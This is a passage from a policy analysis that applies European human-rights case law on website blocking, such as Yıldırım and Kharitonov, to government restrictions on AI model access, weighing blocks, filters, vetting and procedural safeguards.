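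The European judges found that the block violated Article 10. Turkish law did not authorise blocking an entire service like this one. The Turkish court had relied on the authority's word without checking whether a narrower measure was possible, and the law didn't require it to check.

*Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2020, concerned Kharitonov's news site about electronic publishing. In December 2012 Russia's drug control agency decided to block a collection of folk tales about cannabis on another site. Both sites used the same American hosting company and shared an IP address, so blocking that address also cut off Kharitonov's site for about three months. The regulator could have found the other sites at that address with a common Internet tool, but the law didn't require it to look. Nobody notified Kharitonov, no court approved the block,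 and the Russian courts that heard his complaint checked only whether the regulator had followed the letter of the law.

Such side effects were common in Russia. The European Information Society Institute, a Slovak organisation that intervened in the case, said that 97 per cent of the Internet resources blocked there in June 2017 (6,335,850 of 6,522,629) were unintended targets.

In both cases the judges held that the blocks failed the first part of the test, a proper basis in law, and did not decide whether the blocks were necessary. The rulings therefore establish that a law on blocking must limit officials' discretion and protect people whom the block was never meant to affect, but not that blocking a whole service is always disproportionate. *European Court of Human Rights rules that collateral website blocking violates freedom* (2020), a commentary in the Journal of Intellectual Property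 Law & Practice, adds that blocking by address is especially intrusive and that the judges might be slower to condemn milder methods.

One judge in the Turkish case, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, went much further in a separate opinion, writing that blocking the Internet, or parts of it, for whole populations "can never be justified", even for national security. The ruling doesn't adopt his view.

### Does the test protect foreigners from a producer state?

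Human-rights law protects people much less when a producer state abroad withholds its technology from them than when the state they live in cuts them off, as Turkey and Russia have done. The United States is not a party to the European Convention, but it has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 19 is similar to the Convention's Article 10. The United Nations committee that interprets the covenant said in 2011 that restrictions should generally be specific to content and that generic bans on particular sites and systems are incompatible with the covenant. But the United States has long argued that the covenant doesn't bind it outside its territory.

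Even a country bound by the European Convention owes these duties only to people within its jurisdiction. If France ordered a French AI company to refuse all users in Kenya, those users would struggle to show that they were within France's jurisdiction.

The arguments are stronger for people inside the producer state, including foreign residents. They are also stronger for the developer, because the government stops a willing supplier from reaching willing customers. Article 10 covers the means of spreading information as well as the information itself. But neither ruling concerned machine-generated answers, so it is uncertain how far the protection would extend to chatbots.

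In the United States, limiting access to AI models would be a First Amendment question. EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged the encryption export rules in the 1990s, argues that such limits raise the same free-speech concerns as those rules. The comparison fits open-weight models better than a hosted service such as Fable 5.

The Americans who lost Fable 5 were cut off by a measure aimed at others, much as Yıldırım was. The US government could reply that Anthropic shut them out, not the order. Russia made a similar argument in Kharitonov's case, because private Internet providers had carried out the block, but the judges still held the state responsible. However, the Russian regulator had itself listed the shared address, whereas the June order left Anthropic to decide how to comply.

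The cases are also alike in their secrecy. Russian courts refused to give Kharitonov the blocking decision, and the US government does not publish "is informed" letters, according to Just Security.

A producer state can still use the test to guide policy, but the model's thresholds depend on whose benefits the state counts. If half of a system's benefit goes to foreigners and the government ignores that half, every threshold halves, and blocking becomes the best option at 9,500 instead of 19,000. A government that tells allies it considers their interests should use the higher figure. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the June order came without published criteria and, at first, without exemptions for allies.

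### What counts as a lever that works?

The necessity step suggests that a government should use the least restrictive lever that works, but the choice depends on what "works" means. Suppose a government will tolerate a harm of no more than 5, and *H* is 400. In the model, a filter leaves a harm of 40, so it fails. Vetting leaves 4, so the government would choose vetting, even though its net value is 16 and the filter's is 55. By setting a strict limit on harm, officials can make a severe measure look necessary even when it does more damage than it prevents. The last step of the proportionality test guards against this by comparing the burden with the benefit.

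A strict limit can be right if the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, because averaging gains and losses then hides the outcome that matters most. Such a limit is much harder to defend for ordinary fraud or piracy.

### Filters that screen everyone

A filter screens every user and so may affect more people than a block, although the rule seems to favour filters. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered an order to make a Belgian Internet provider filter its customers' traffic for pirated material. It ruled that EU law did not allow such a filter, according to the European Court of Human Rights' summary in Yıldırım's case. The filter would have applied to every customer without distinction, for an unlimited time and at the provider's expense. The EU judges cited the protection of personal data and the freedom to receive information and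 to conduct business.

A filter on a hosted AI model is in one respect less intrusive than a filter on Internet traffic, because the AI company must already process a request to answer it. An Internet provider can carry a message without reading it. The additional intrusion of an AI filter comes from classifying requests, storing them and letting employees review them.

The model can include this loss. If users would give up another 10 per cent of the benefit to avoid being screened, the filter keeps 85 per cent instead of 95, and it is best when *H* is between about 17 and 687, instead of 5.6 and 768. The objection therefore strengthens the case for leaving minor harms unfiltered, but a filter is still best over a wide range. The objection also shows that officials can't assume filtering is the mildest lever. They have to count how many people each measure affects and how much each person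 loses, including privacy.

### Identity checks and records

Vetting requires personal information, and companies already collect a lot of it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on running AI models, reports that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, although approved customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's cloud service has a standard 90-day tier of abuse monitoring and a 60-day tier for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, when a request could serve attack or defence.

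Because a government might obtain both the identity records and the logs, a journalist or dissident might reasonably avoid such a service, even if nobody ever examines them.

Courts allow limits on anonymity. In a Finnish case that Pinto de Albuquerque quotes, the European judges said that online privacy must sometimes yield to preventing crime or protecting others. Records also make other measures more precise. Anderljung and Hazell note that a company can look for users who repeatedly produce suspicious material instead of judging each answer separately, and logs can help the police trace an attacker.

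How intrusive vetting is depends partly on its design. A company can vet a hospital without collecting every employee's passport, delete identity documents after checking them, and keep logs separate from names. Vetting is also easier to justify for a few hundred organisations with access to a dangerous model than for everyone who uses a chatbot.

These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the company can't investigate misuse unless someone can connect a name to a log.

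### Mild controls that lead to stronger ones

A control that is acceptable now may make a worse one easier later. Hoefer argues in Tech Policy Press that the important new things about the June order were its legal instrument and the precedent it set. Technical systems can have the same effect. Once a company records its users' nationality, a government can more easily order it to exclude a particular nationality.

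A government that filters prohibited material can also end up banning discussion of the filter's weaknesses. *ECtHR* (Voorhoof, 2020) summarises four judgments against Russia from the same day, including Kharitonov's. In another of the four, the European Court of Human Rights' *Engels v. Russia* (2020), a website owner had to remove information about tools for bypassing filters, or the authorities would have blocked his whole site. A government could similarly ban research on AI jailbreaks, although companies need that research to repair their filters.

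But the lack of a mild control can also lead to a severe one. Turkey blocked YouTube because it couldn't filter individual pages. Anthropic switched off two models because it couldn't check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check, Americans would have kept access in June, although foreigners would have been easier to exclude.

The model can also include the risk of expansion. Suppose that building a filter creates a chance *p* that the government later blocks the system without good reason, which would reduce the net value to zero. When *H* is 40, open access has a net value of 60 and a filter 91. With the added risk, the filter is worth 91(1 − *p*), which is more than open access unless *p* exceeds about 34 per cent. When *H* is 10, the values are 90 and 94, and open access is better if *p* exceeds about 4 per cent. The risk of expansion is therefore a good reason not to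 build controls against minor harms, but a weaker one when the harm is serious.

### Comparing the safeguards

Safeguards can lower both the risk that restrictions will expand and the harm from mistakes. Pinto de Albuquerque listed 11 minimum requirements for a law on Internet blocking, including a time limit, notice with reasons to those affected, and an appeal to a court. The Federation of American Scientists compares its plan for published criteria and outside assessors with FedRAMP, the US government's procedure for approving cloud services, and accepts that outside assessment would take time and money.

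| Safeguard | Mistake it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Favouritism and unpredictable decisions | Attackers may learn how to qualify |
| Notice with reasons | Orders that affected people can't contest | Officials may claim that the reasons are secret |
| Time limit | Emergency measures that become permanent | Officials can renew the measure |
| Independent assessment | Wrong or exaggerated evidence | It takes time, and assessors may depend on the government |
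| Appeal | Unlawful or unfair decisions | The ruling may come too late |

Published criteria would help most in choosing trusted partners. They would have helped less in June 2026, when the two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. An independent assessment within a few days would have addressed that dispute.

A judge can review a block even when the government has to act quickly. The Turkish law in Yıldırım's case let a prosecutor order an urgent block, but the prosecutor had to send it to a judge within 24 hours, and the judge had to decide within another 24. A similar rule would have brought the June order before a judge by Sunday 14 June. The Turkish procedure failed because the law didn't require the judge to consider a narrower measure, so a deadline is useful only if the law also says what the judge must check.

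Time limits need enforcement too. Turkish law required a block to end automatically when the authorities dropped the prosecution behind it. Yıldırım told the European Court of Human Rights that he still couldn't reach his site in April 2012, more than a year after he believed they had dropped it. In *Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020), heard by the same court, the authorities had blocked a whole website over one prohibited item and kept it blocked after the item was gone. A safer rule would make the block lapse on a fixed date unless officials gave new evidence for keeping it.

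Appeals are often too slow to restore access in time. Kharitonov applied to the European judges in December 2013 about a block that had lasted three months, and received a ruling six and a half years later. A frontier model could be obsolete long before then. Short orders can also end before any court rules on them, as happened in Legion LegalTech's lawsuit. American courts can sometimes still decide such a case if the government is likely to repeat the order and each order would end too soon for review. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls on Anthropic, but Legion dropped its claims before the court had to consider whether that exception applied.
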